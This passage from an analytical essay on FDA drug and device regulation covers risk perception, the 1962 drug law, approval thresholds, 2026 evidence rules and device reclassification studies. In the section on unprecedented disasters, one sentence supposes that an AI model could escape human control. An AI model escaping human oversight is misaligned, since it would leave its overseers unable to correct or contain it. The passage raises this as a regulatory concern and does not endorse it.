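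Huber doubted that psychology could explain the division, since old technologies cause rare catastrophes too. But psychology does help explain which dangers voters want governments to control. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefits of various activities, and concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. Britain's HSE makes a similar but much smaller distinction, tolerating ten times as much risk for workers as for the public.

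Starr assumed that people accept the risks they live with, but they may know little about those risks or have no practical way to avoid them. When Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), many thought the existing risks of common technologies were too high.

Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarised a decade of surveys on how people judge risks. Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the differences between hazards. People dreaded hazards that seemed uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. Unfamiliar hazards were new, invisible or slow to cause harm. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts,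 whose answers followed the number of deaths more closely, ranked it 20th.

The same ranking shows that fear can't explain which products the FDA reviews before sale. League members ranked prescription antibiotics 28th and vaccinations last, yet both need that review. They ranked smoking fourth, but cigarettes that have been on the market long enough are exempt. Fear explains the regulation of nuclear power much better than that of medicine.

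Experiments on harmful acts come closer to a regulator's choice. For *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. Parents who wanted only to keep their child alive would accept any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000. Many participants set a much lower limit, and some would accept no deaths from the vaccine. Psychologists call this omission bias, a preference for harm caused by inaction over harm caused by action. Officials likewise seem more responsible for deaths caused by a drug they approved than for deaths that a drug they withheld would have prevented.

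But these questions were hypothetical, and later researchers disagreed about how strong the bias is. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb (2003) worded their questions about vaccines differently and found little sign of it. Other experiments, including a large replication in 2020, found that people judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful omissions. Nobody has shown that experienced drug reviewers share the bias to the same degree.

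### Disasters without precedent

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, addresses the opposite mistake in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). The title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which many people each take too much from a shared resource, such as a fishery. People can see a fishery decline and agree on limits. Wiener is concerned with rare global catastrophes, which give no such warning, and suggests three reasons why societies neglect them:

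- **No recent example.** People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall a similar one. Nobody can recall a disaster that has never happened.
- **Too many victims to picture.** Sympathy doesn't grow in step with the number of deaths. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, people gave about twice as much to help one named girl as they gave after reading statistics about millions of hungry people.
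- **Nobody left to punish.** The threat of lawsuits or lost elections deters people only if courts and voters survive to carry it out.

The history of American drug and device law supports the first reason. Congress passed the 1938 drug law after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, the 1962 law after thalidomide, and the 1976 device law after injuries from a contraceptive. The third reason follows from how deterrence works. A company that expects to lose everything in a catastrophe already wants to avoid one, but it has no additional reason to consider other people's losses.

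Some governments have nevertheless prepared for disasters outside living memory. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and reached that goal by about 2011. This was an easy case because the search was cheap and harmed no industry. It also followed a comet's collision with Jupiter in 1994, which gave politicians the vivid example that Wiener considers important.

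Slovic's finding that people dread technologies with catastrophic potential can be reconciled with Wiener's argument. Slovic's participants were judging hazards that a researcher had put in front of them, and they could associate nuclear power with Hiroshima. Wiener argues that experts tend to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes without such images, which reverses the usual pattern.

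Most of the pressures that make regulators strict therefore weaken when the harm is unprecedented. Officials fear blame for injuries that journalists can report, an agency's reputation can suffer only if people survive to judge it, and Congress usually creates a gatekeeper only after an accident. The first four explanations predict that regulators will be too cautious about a new heart valve, while Wiener's predicts that they won't be cautious enough about a technology that could end civilisation. Regulators could make both mistakes with the same AI model. They might scrutinise medical advice that injured a named patient while paying little attention to the chance that the model escapes human control.

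Wiener argues for acting early because society couldn't learn from the first mistake, not simply because the risks are uncertain, which is true of almost every new product. Wiener doesn't conclude that governments should restrict everything that might cause a catastrophe, since a precaution against one disaster can make another more likely, for example by blocking a technology that would have prevented it.

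### When unequal treatment is reasonable

Some of the strictness towards medicine has a better justification than fear or politics. Patients can't judge a drug or an implant themselves, so they rely on doctors. Seidman notes that doctors don't bear the consequences of a bad choice and learn little from treating a few patients, so they depend heavily on what manufacturers tell them. Manufacturers made bolder claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where the rules were looser, than in the United States.

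Schmidt gave the senators an example of doctors being badly misled by their own experience. In the 1940s and 1950s many doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. When researchers ran controlled trials, they found that it didn't work. In 1971 Arthur Herbst linked it to vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. An ordinary trial would not have revealed a cancer that appeared 15 to 20 years later, but requiring proof of benefit would have kept the drug from most of those women.

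Medical products also suit this kind of rule because companies can test them on a limited number of people. JenaValve learned a good deal about its valve from just 180 patients. Nobody could run a similar trial of coal power, or of an event that happens once and affects everyone. It makes sense for a regulator to ask for a trial where one is possible, but how easy a technology is to test does not indicate how dangerous it is.

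A patient can consent to an operation, which by Starr's reasoning should permit more risk, and Seidman quotes two pharmacologists who wanted doctors to make such decisions for individual patients. But consent means little without reliable information, and the required trials supply much of it. People downwind of a coal plant never agreed to breathe its smoke, so regulators cannot use consent to justify having tolerated it for so long. They could not use it to justify an AI catastrophe either, since most of the victims would have had no say in whether anyone built the system.

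## Do approval agencies reject or delay too much?

Blame and reputation give the FDA reasons to be too cautious, but that doesn't prove that it is. Economists first tested whether the agency was too cautious by studying the 1962 drug law, which Congress passed after the thalidomide disaster. Companies already had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. The new law also required evidence that the drug worked, gave the agency control over human trials and removed the time limit on its decisions.

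### The 1962 law and the fall in new drugs

Between 1951 and 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year, meaning drugs whose active chemical nobody had sold before. From 1963 to 1970 the average was 16.1. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to work out how much of this fall was due to the law, and whether patients gained or lost overall:

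1. Peltzman fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962, relating the number of new drugs to the size of the drug market two years earlier and the number of drugs already introduced. Extended beyond 1962, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year. Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall to the law.
2. Prices and market shares gave an estimate of how much buyers valued new drugs beyond what they paid. On this measure, the missing drugs cost consumers about $420 million for each year the law was in force.
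3. The law should also have saved money that patients used to waste on useless drugs. If false claims had misled doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned the truth. But the drugs' average market share was 8.3% one year after launch and still 8.3% after four years, so Peltzman concluded that there had been very little waste to prevent.

After adjustments, the net loss was $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions. The article did not cover safety, but Peltzman did in a longer study. According to Seidman, that study suggested that society should accept more disasters like thalidomide in return for faster breakthroughs. That part was highly speculative, because nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented.

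Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that Peltzman's equation accounted only for demand. Companies might have used up the easiest discoveries in the 1950s, or thalidomide might have made them and their customers more careful regardless of the law. To separate these causes, they compared the United States with Britain, which until 1971 did not require formal proof that a drug worked. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They estimated that American regulation had multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3. This evidence is better than Peltzman's and still implies that regulation had a large effect, but much of the decline would have happened anyway.

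The third step has a different problem. Steady sales show that a drug is useful only if doctors can tell whether it works. Diethylstilbestrol sold well for years although it didn't prevent miscarriages. At a Senate hearing in 1973, Gaylord Nelson made a similar point about a drug that doctors prescribed often, though according to most experts they should hardly have used it at all. Peltzman did check his result against the choices of hospitals and expert panels, which suggested that fewer than 10% of new chemical entities were ineffective, both before and after the law. But his main estimate left out products that combined existing ingredients, and these made up many of the 700 or more older drugs that the FDA removed as ineffective. So although the law probably did reduce innovation, its benefits were larger than Peltzman calculated.

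### The drug lag

Critics also compared which drugs patients could get in different countries. The pharmacologist William Wardell listed the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971 and found that the United States was well behind. He reviewed the medical evidence for each drug and judged that Britain had gained more from earlier access than it had lost through side effects.

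In 1973 FDA officials told Nelson's committee that Americans were not missing any valuable drug known to be safe and effective. Seidman points out that this was nearly a tautology, since the FDA decided what counted as known. A year later the head of its drug bureau conceded that some of the missing drugs offered modest improvements. The agency had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, which several FDA employees blamed on one distrustful official with the power to block the drugs.

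Practolol, a heart drug that Peltzman cited to the senators, shows why it can be risky to count every missing drug as a loss. It suited some patients with asthma who could not tolerate the alternative sold in America. But it also severely damaged the eyes and abdomens of some British patients, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The American delay therefore protected some patients from these injuries, though it also deprived others of a useful drug.

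The lag later reversed. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2012) compared approvals from 2001 to 2010 and found a median review time of 322 days at the FDA and 366 days at the European Medicines Agency. Of the drugs that both agencies approved, the FDA approved about 64% first. The old drug lag is therefore good evidence about the FDA of the 1960s and early 1970s, but not about the agency today.

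### Faster reviews and their deadlines

One reason for the change was a 1992 law under which drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers. In return, the agency aims to decide most applications by set deadlines. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months to 14 between 1993 and 2001, according to the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

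Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster access was worth between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew at no more than 56,000 years. They calculated the benefit by estimating the economic value of earlier sales, to companies as well as patients, and converting the dollars into years of life. They did not count patients whose lives the faster reviews had saved. As with Peltzman's figures, the result depends on the assumption that what people buy is good for them.

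The same auditors found that 3.1% of new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees began were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% of those approved in the next eight years. That is a small difference, given how few drugs companies withdraw. The deadlines may have done more harm. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind.

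The first figure is very imprecise, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 27.8, and FDA staff disputed the data. However, a larger 2012 study by Carpenter and three other colleagues also found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. These results suggest that reviewers make worse decisions when they run out of time, which an agency could address by hiring more reviewers. They don't show that short reviews are dangerous in general, since many quick approvals came well before the deadline.

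### How much evidence should an agency demand?

Historical comparisons can't tell an agency where to set its standard of proof. Bayesian decision analysis is a method of calculating one. A drug trial normally succeeds if its result would have had no more than a 2.5% chance of occurring with a useless drug. A lower threshold is stricter. The method chooses the threshold that minimises expected harm, which is the sum of two products:

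- the chance that the drug is useless × the chance that it passes anyway × the harm of a false approval
- the chance that the drug works × the chance that it fails the trial × the harm of a false rejection

Suppose half of the drugs tested work. In a trial of a given size, a drug that works beats the placebo by three standard errors on average (a standard error measures how much the result varies by chance). A false approval does 100 units of harm, because patients suffer side effects without any benefit. A false rejection does 1,000 units of harm if the disease is deadly, but only 5 if it is mild.

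| Threshold | Chance of rejecting a drug that works | Expected harm, deadly disease | Expected harm, mild disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 34% | 168 | 1.1 |
| 2.5% | 15% | 76 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 4% | 26 | 5.1 |
| 23% | 1% | 17 | 11.5 |

At the usual 2.5% threshold, for example, the expected harm for the deadly disease is about 1 from approving drugs that don't work (0.5 × 0.025 × 100) plus 75 from rejecting drugs that do (0.5 × 0.15 × 1,000), so a looser threshold is better. For the mild disease, the strictest threshold in the table is best.

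A formula also gives the best cut-off. If a working drug beats the placebo by *d* standard errors on average, the trial should count as a success when the result exceeds *d*/2 − ln(*R*)/*d* standard errors. *R* is the harm of a false rejection divided by the harm of a false approval, multiplied by the odds that the drug works. For the deadly disease, *R* is 10, which gives a cut-off of 0.73 standard errors. A useless drug would exceed that cut-off 23% of the time.

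The formula can also justify extreme caution. If a false approval did 100,000 units of harm instead of 100, the best threshold for the deadly disease would be about 0.1%, even though the agency would then reject half of the drugs that worked. A finding that the FDA is too strict with cancer drugs therefore doesn't show that regulators are too strict with products that could do far more harm.

#### From pancreatic cancer to prostate cancer

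Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, applied the method to 25 leading causes of death in the United States. They measured the severity of each disease by adding its yearly deaths to the years people lived with disability, then dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Severity was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The same calculation for the side effects of medical treatment gave 0.07. For every disease, they used this figure as the harm of a useless drug.

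They also let the trial's size vary. A larger trial makes both mistakes rarer, but it gives more people a drug that may be useless and delays a good drug for everyone else.

| Disease | Severity | Best number of patients in each half of the trial | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
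| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The best threshold was looser than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases and stricter for five, including diabetes and breast cancer. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gave ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

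The stricter standard for prostate cancer drugs would not mean rejecting more good ones. Because the disease is common and usually slow, the best trial is large enough to miss only about 2% of the drugs that work. For pancreatic cancer, by contrast, even the smaller trial would need more than 2,000 patients, about 9% of all the Americans who had the disease.

The 27.9% figure depends heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs tested work. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if 60% worked, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer would rise to 51.2%, so a useless drug would be more likely to pass than fail. If only one drug in five works, the best threshold for the deadly disease in the worked example above falls from 23% to about 12%. The method gives good reason to accept weaker evidence for deadlier diseases, but not to settle on any particular percentage.

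#### A device for heart failure

Severity scores can't show what patients would accept. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey in which people with heart failure chose between imaginary devices with different risks and benefits. The main case was a device that would give patients an extra year of life with marked physical limitations, but would raise the chance of death within 30 days by 0.5 percentage points and the chance of complications by 10 points.

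For a trial of 1,200 patients, the best threshold was 3.2%, close to the usual 2.5%. The patients' answers implied that a false approval was about 3.5 times as bad as a false rejection. The usual threshold would suit people who thought a false approval was nearly five times as bad.

The result varied a lot with the device's benefit and patients' willingness to take risks. If the device gave 0.8 extra years instead of one, the best threshold fell to 0.4%, and at 0.7 years the agency should have rejected the device without a trial. Patients who were more willing to take risks, many of whom already had a heart device, would have preferred a threshold of 9.4%. The most cautious patients would not have wanted the device even if it worked. The FDA and device makers, including Abbott and Medtronic, helped to pay for the study, and employees of both the agency and the industry co-wrote it. These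 ties are a reason to treat the assumptions with care, although the main result hardly favours the industry.

### What the calculation leaves out

Both applications assume that the FDA approves anything below the threshold. In practice it also considers the severity of the disease and the size of the benefit. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention that it approved eteplirsen for a muscle-wasting disease in 2016 and aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease in 2021, although the results for both drugs were disputed. So for some severe diseases, the agency was already more lenient than a strict 2.5% threshold would allow.

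The calculation also assumes a fixed supply of drugs, but companies would respond to a looser threshold. At 27.9%, a useless compound would have a better than one in four chance of approval, so companies might profit from testing many more of them. Suppose this lowered the share of tested drugs that work from half to one in ten. Out of 100 drugs tested, about 10 useful ones and 25 useless ones would pass, so most approved drugs would not work. A looser threshold could also bring more good drugs to trial by making development cheaper, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

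Approving many useless drugs would also damage trust. If approval became weak evidence that a drug works, doctors might ignore good new drugs, and patients might be less willing to join further trials of drugs they could already get from a pharmacy. On the other hand, the calculation treats a false approval as permanent, although the agency can withdraw a drug when better evidence arrives, which helps more the faster the agency acts.

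### When approval was the mistake

Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, is the best-known recent case of a harmful approval. The FDA approved it in May 1999 after a six-month review. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients found that 0.4% of those taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking an older painkiller. Merck argued that the older drug protected the heart, and the FDA did not strengthen the label until 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

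That estimate is hard to reconcile with the upper limit of 56,000 lost years of life that Philipson and colleagues calculated for all the withdrawn drugs they studied. If only a tenth of the lower number of cases were fatal, and each person who died lost ten years of life, Vioxx alone would account for 88,000 lost years.

A stricter threshold would not have stopped Vioxx, however, because the drug did relieve pain. The trials before approval, in which about 5,000 patients took it, did not reveal the danger. Longer trials might have, but the larger failure was that the drug stayed on sale for about four and a half years after the first warning in March 2000. Vioxx is better evidence for stronger post-market surveillance than for slower approval.

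Accelerated approval more directly tests what happens when the FDA accepts weaker evidence. Since 1992, the programme has let the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease because it improves an indirect measure, such as tumour size. The company must then run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit. This has sometimes worked extremely well. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) gives the example of imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Its effect on deaths later showed up in national cancer statistics.

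Most drugs in the programme have done less well. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approved uses of cancer drugs for more than five years. Only 20 (43%) had shown a benefit to survival or quality of life in the later trials, and companies had withdrawn 10. Removal can be slow. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A trial of about 1,700 women found in 2019 that it didn't work, but it remained on the market until 2023.

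These results make it hard to argue that the FDA is still much too strict with cancer drugs, although a drug that has not shown a benefit may still have one, and dying patients may reasonably accept poor odds. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculation for pancreatic cancer, about 22% of approved drugs would be useless. The share of accelerated cancer approvals without a demonstrated benefit is more than twice as high. The argument that the FDA is too cautious is stronger for severe diseases where it still asks for full-scale trials, such as cirrhosis, which Montazerhodjat and Lo rank close behind pancreatic cancer.

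### The FDA's evidence rules in 2026

The FDA has moved towards asking for less new trial evidence. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with what researchers knew beforehand. According to *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (Gelman, 2026), the draft still requires companies to control the rate of false positives when they use no substantial earlier evidence. When they do use such evidence, that rate becomes less meaningful, because it is calculated by assuming that the drug has no effect, and the earlier evidence may already suggest otherwise.

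Four statisticians warned in the medical journal *JAMA* that companies could choose favourable starting assumptions. Gelman, who co-wrote a more supportive comment, also in *JAMA*, accepts that bad assumptions give bad results, and wants companies to state their assumptions openly and show how much they affect the results. Using earlier evidence this way would help with one weakness of the decision analysis, its guess that half of all drugs work, but would not by itself make the threshold depend on how deadly the disease is.

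The number of trials matters more. The FDA traditionally expected two successful trials of a new drug. A useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial and a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. In February 2026 Prasad and Makary, then two of the agency's leaders, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. That evidence can come from laboratory work on how the drug acts, animal studies or results from similar drugs. They argued that a second trial costs $30 million to $150 million, adds little when scientists understand how the drug works, and gives false comfort if both trials are badly designed.

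The change is smaller than it sounds because, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes, the law has allowed approval on one trial since 1997, and most cancer drugs already reached the market that way. Former senior officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, 2026). The FDA has since put the policy into revised draft guidance (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026). A separate draft covers therapies designed for individual patients with rare diseases (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026).

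By Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculations, requiring two trials at the usual threshold was too strict for all 25 diseases, including prostate cancer. Requiring one trial is close to the best standard for heart disease, far too strict for pancreatic cancer, and slightly too lenient for diabetes unless the confirmatory evidence makes up the difference. The FDA can still ask for a second trial if a drug's mechanism is vague, the outcome is indirect or the first trial has flaws, but Prasad and Makary do not list mildness of the disease as a reason.

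## What happened when medical devices were regulated less strictly?

Calculations of the best standard of proof rest on assumptions about what companies and patients would do, which can be checked against experience. The FDA has moved some types of medical device to a lower regulatory class while leaving similar types where they were. For years, Europe also let companies sell high-risk devices on much less evidence than the United States required. Economists have used both cases to measure the effects of lighter review, and the two leading studies seem to disagree. Rogers found that lighter review brought many more new products with little sign of extra harm. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, concluded that Europe should have required more testing.

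### Moving devices to a lower class

Rogers studied devices that the FDA had moved into less strict classes. The FDA moved 12 types of device, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II, so that companies could use 510(k) clearance instead of premarket approval. It also moved simpler products, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I, mostly in 1996 and 1998, and stopped reviewing them before sale.

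For each device type, Rogers measured how much patents, new companies and accident reports changed after the move, then subtracted the change over the same years in types that had not moved. Extended-wear contact lenses, for example, stayed in Class III when daily-wear lenses left it. This method, called difference-in-differences, is only as reliable as the comparison group, so Rogers used three: types with similar figures before the move, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA moved only years later.

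It seems unlikely that the FDA tended to reclassify devices just as technical breakthroughs arrived, a pattern that could have explained the new patents. The agency took about ten years to reclassify daily-wear contact lenses, largely because the evidence it needed was in companies' confidential applications. Rogers also excluded reclassifications that companies had requested, since a company may petition when it already has a product ready.

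The December 2025 version of the paper gives these results for the comparison group that Rogers prefers, the types with similar figures beforehand:

| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | Up about 140% | Up 62%, not statistically significant |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | Up about 315% | Not applicable |
| Companies patenting in the field for the first time | Up 164% | Up 72% |
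| Price of procedures that use the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious accident reports | Up, not statistically significant | Down |

Some of the percentages are large because the starting numbers were small. Companies had been submitting about one new device a year for each Class III type, and this rose to about four. Patent quality also improved, judging by how often later patents cited them. Submissions rose by about 850% among companies with the least FDA experience and by 50% among those with the most, so premarket approval had probably been keeping newcomers out.

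The fall in prices is less certain. Rogers' 32% is a change in the logarithm of price, which is equivalent to a fall of about 27%. It covers only the 15 device types that a language model could link to procedures in insurance claims. When Rogers used links made by human coders instead, the fall was about 13%.

### Did more patients come to harm?

In Rogers' preferred comparison for Class III devices, reports of patients going to hospital rose by about three a year for each type of device, from an average of one every four years. That increase was statistically significant, although the increase in all serious events together was not. The other two comparison groups showed increases in hospitalization reports of about the same size, but with wider margins of error.

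More people may have been using the devices, but Rogers could match only three of the 12 types to procedure counts, which is too few to check this. Twelve types are also too few to reveal a rare disaster. If one reclassification in 20 led to a scandal, a sample of 12 would contain no scandals about half the time.

For devices that moved to Class I, Rogers estimates that hospitalisations were 61% to 71% lower than they would otherwise have been. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a presentation on an earlier draft, questioned the data behind this kind of result. The current estimate is a fall of 1.77 hospitalisation reports a year, which can't be a simple decline because the reclassified types had averaged only 0.14 a year. Reports rose in general, but rose less for the reclassified types. The FDA's database added reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors in 1993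 and from manufacturers in 1996, when the agency was also moving many devices to Class I. If the comparison group had many previously unrecorded accidents, it would have seemed to become more dangerous.

Rogers has since added several checks. Reports from people other than manufacturers also fell. Recalls stayed level with those of similar devices for about seven years, then dropped by roughly half. In 2015, long after it changed its database, the FDA stopped reviewing more than 200 other types of Class II device, and neither serious accidents nor recalls changed noticeably. The 2015 result is good evidence that ending review of simple devices did little harm, but the evidence that it made them safer is much weaker.

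Fiedler also doubted that the Class III results would apply to other devices in that class, because the FDA had chosen unusual ones to downgrade. Rogers accepts that the estimates describe the lower-risk devices in each class. We can't use them to predict what would happen if the FDA stopped requiring premarket approval for new heart valves.

### Lawsuits as a substitute for review

Rogers gives two explanations for why safety might improve after review ends. One is that companies become easier to sue. The 1976 device law stops states from imposing safety requirements that differ from federal ones, and in the early 1990s courts often used it to block lawsuits over devices with 510(k) clearance. A company whose product moved to Class I lost this defence and had more reason to prevent injuries.

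The Supreme Court later tied protection from lawsuits to the strictness of the review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it allowed a patient to sue over a pacemaker part with 510(k) clearance because the FDA had only compared the part with older products. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that had passed premarket approval. The catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after the doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure.

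The Court ruled 8–1 for Medtronic. Premarket approval requires a company to make the device almost exactly as the FDA approved it, so a jury that called the design unsafe would in effect be imposing a different requirement. Patients can still sue a company that breaks the FDA's rules. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, argued that Congress had passed the law to protect patients and had not meant to take away their right to compensation.

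Rogers found some support for the lawsuit explanation by comparing large companies with small ones, which have less to fear from a judgment they could not pay. After devices moved to Class I, the chance of filing a patent that mentioned safety more than doubled among the largest companies but rose less among small ones. Serious accidents also fell less among small companies. Safety did not improve in 2015, when most of the reclassified devices had no legal protection to lose.

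However, *Lohr* had already weakened the protection for 510(k) devices in June 1996, so a device that moved to Class I in 1998 had less protection to lose. Large companies may also have had better engineers, or more to fear from bad publicity.

Rogers' other explanation is that engineers and doctors learn how a type of device tends to fail. They can then write standards to prevent those failures, so a full review of each new model adds less. Rogers estimated how long each type had existed and compared this with the change in safety after reclassification. On average, the share of accidents that were serious did not rise after a move from Class III if the type was at least about 30 years old, or after a move from Class II if it was at least 63. More than 80% of Class III types are over 30 years old.

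These ages are too uncertain to use as rules. They come from straight lines fitted to scattered results, and a language model supplied some of the dates. With a different measure of safety, the link with age was only borderline for Class III devices and indistinguishable from noise for Class II.

Rogers estimates that reclassification is worth roughly $53 million a year for each device type, based mainly on the value of new patents. A Cato Institute brief on a February 2023 draft puts the benefit at up to $55 billion a year across all Class II devices. Fiedler questioned how Rogers converted patent values into profits, and neither figure is strong evidence of the size of the benefit.

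### What doctors learned from testing stents

Grennan and Town studied coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open a blocked heart artery. Their data cover nearly 800 American and European hospitals between 2004 and 2013. Both regions treated stents as high-risk devices and required evidence of safety, but the FDA also required large trials to show how well the stents worked.

| | United States | European Union |
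|---|---|---|
| Stents on sale at a time, on average | 11 | 39 |
| Stents with a published trial before sale | 86% | 20% |
| Typical number of patients in those trials | 1,313 | 280 |
| Typical total length of those trials | 28 months | 19 months |

Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier than in America, on average. About four in five European stents never reached America, but these made up only 23% of the stents that European doctors used.

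Grennan and Town used European sales to test whether doctors learned from the American trials. Some stents already on sale in Europe were going through American trials and others were not. At launch, doctors seemed equally unsure about both groups. Over the next two years, use of the stents in trials became steadier and rose on average, while use of the others hardly changed. But European doctors largely abandoned a stent called CoStar after its American trial found that it worked less well than existing ones.

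As a check, Grennan and Town repeated the analysis for artery-widening balloons, which faced similar rules in both regions, and found no such pattern. They also found that doctors learned almost nothing from using stents in ordinary practice, because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and what happened afterwards.

#### Testing as information

Their model treats a trial as a source of information. Nobody knows a new stent's true quality at first, and doctors avoid a stent they are unsure about even if they expect it to be good. The model measures how much doctors know by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of their estimate. Precision adds up as evidence arrives. With the published estimates, it is roughly:

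precision = 10 + 19 + 1.6 × *T*

The 10 represents what doctors know about stents in general, the 19 comes from European testing, and *T* is the number of extra months in an American-style trial. Uncertainty is one divided by the square root of precision. It falls from 0.19 to 0.14 in the first extra year of testing but only to 0.12 in the second, so each extra month reduces it by less than the one before.

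The effect on patients depends on how doctors respond. The table assumes that the same stents stay on sale at the same prices:

| Testing before sale | Share of examined patients who get a stent | Average loss per stent from overestimating its quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| European requirements | 24.0% | $560 |
| 12 more months | 27.9% | $348 |
| 24 more months | 29.7% | $252 |

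Testing also delays new stents and costs money. Grennan and Town assumed a cost of $1.6 million a month, a figure from the industry-backed survey by Makower, Meer and Denend. They calculated the best trial length under two extreme assumptions. If the cost kept no company out of the market, the best trial was 17 months longer than Europe required, and if it kept out many, the best trial was 16 months longer. The actual American delay was 10 months for all stents and 17 months for the more advanced, drug-coated ones, and the difference between American policy and the best policy in the model was not statistically significant. If the industry survey exaggerated the cost of trials, the best trial would be at least as long.

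Grennan and Town estimated that requiring the longer trials would have raised the total benefit to patients and companies in Europe by about 4% to 6%. The gain fell to between 1% and 3% once they accounted for the fact that European doctors could already read the results of American trials. If the United States had cut its testing to the European level, Europe would have lost 6.4%. Light review in Europe therefore worked as well as it did partly because strict review in the United States was producing evidence.

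### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree mostly because they looked at different products. New stents varied a lot in quality, and doctors couldn't tell in advance which were good. Rogers studied devices that the FDA already understood well enough to downgrade. When Grennan and Town halved the initial uncertainty in their model, the extra trial length that was best for patients fell to between one and five months, and patients gained almost nothing from the extra trial.

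Stents would have stayed under strict review even by Rogers' age estimates. Doctors implanted the first coronary stents in 1986, only 18 years before Grennan and Town's data begin.

The studies also count different things. Grennan and Town take the supply of inventions as given, so they leave out stents that nobody developed because approval was too expensive. Rogers found that this kind of loss can be large, but didn't measure what patients lose when doctors know less about how well each device works. Rogers counts submissions, so a new device counts as a gain even if it is worse than the old one. If Grennan and Town had included lost inventions, the trial length they found best would probably have been shorter, though nobody has calculated by how much.

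### Delays for the first company

Some of the delay in approving new devices gives doctors and patients very little information. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company in a new category of device spent about 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than the companies that followed it. That delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Small companies, which can least afford the added cost, were less likely to go first.

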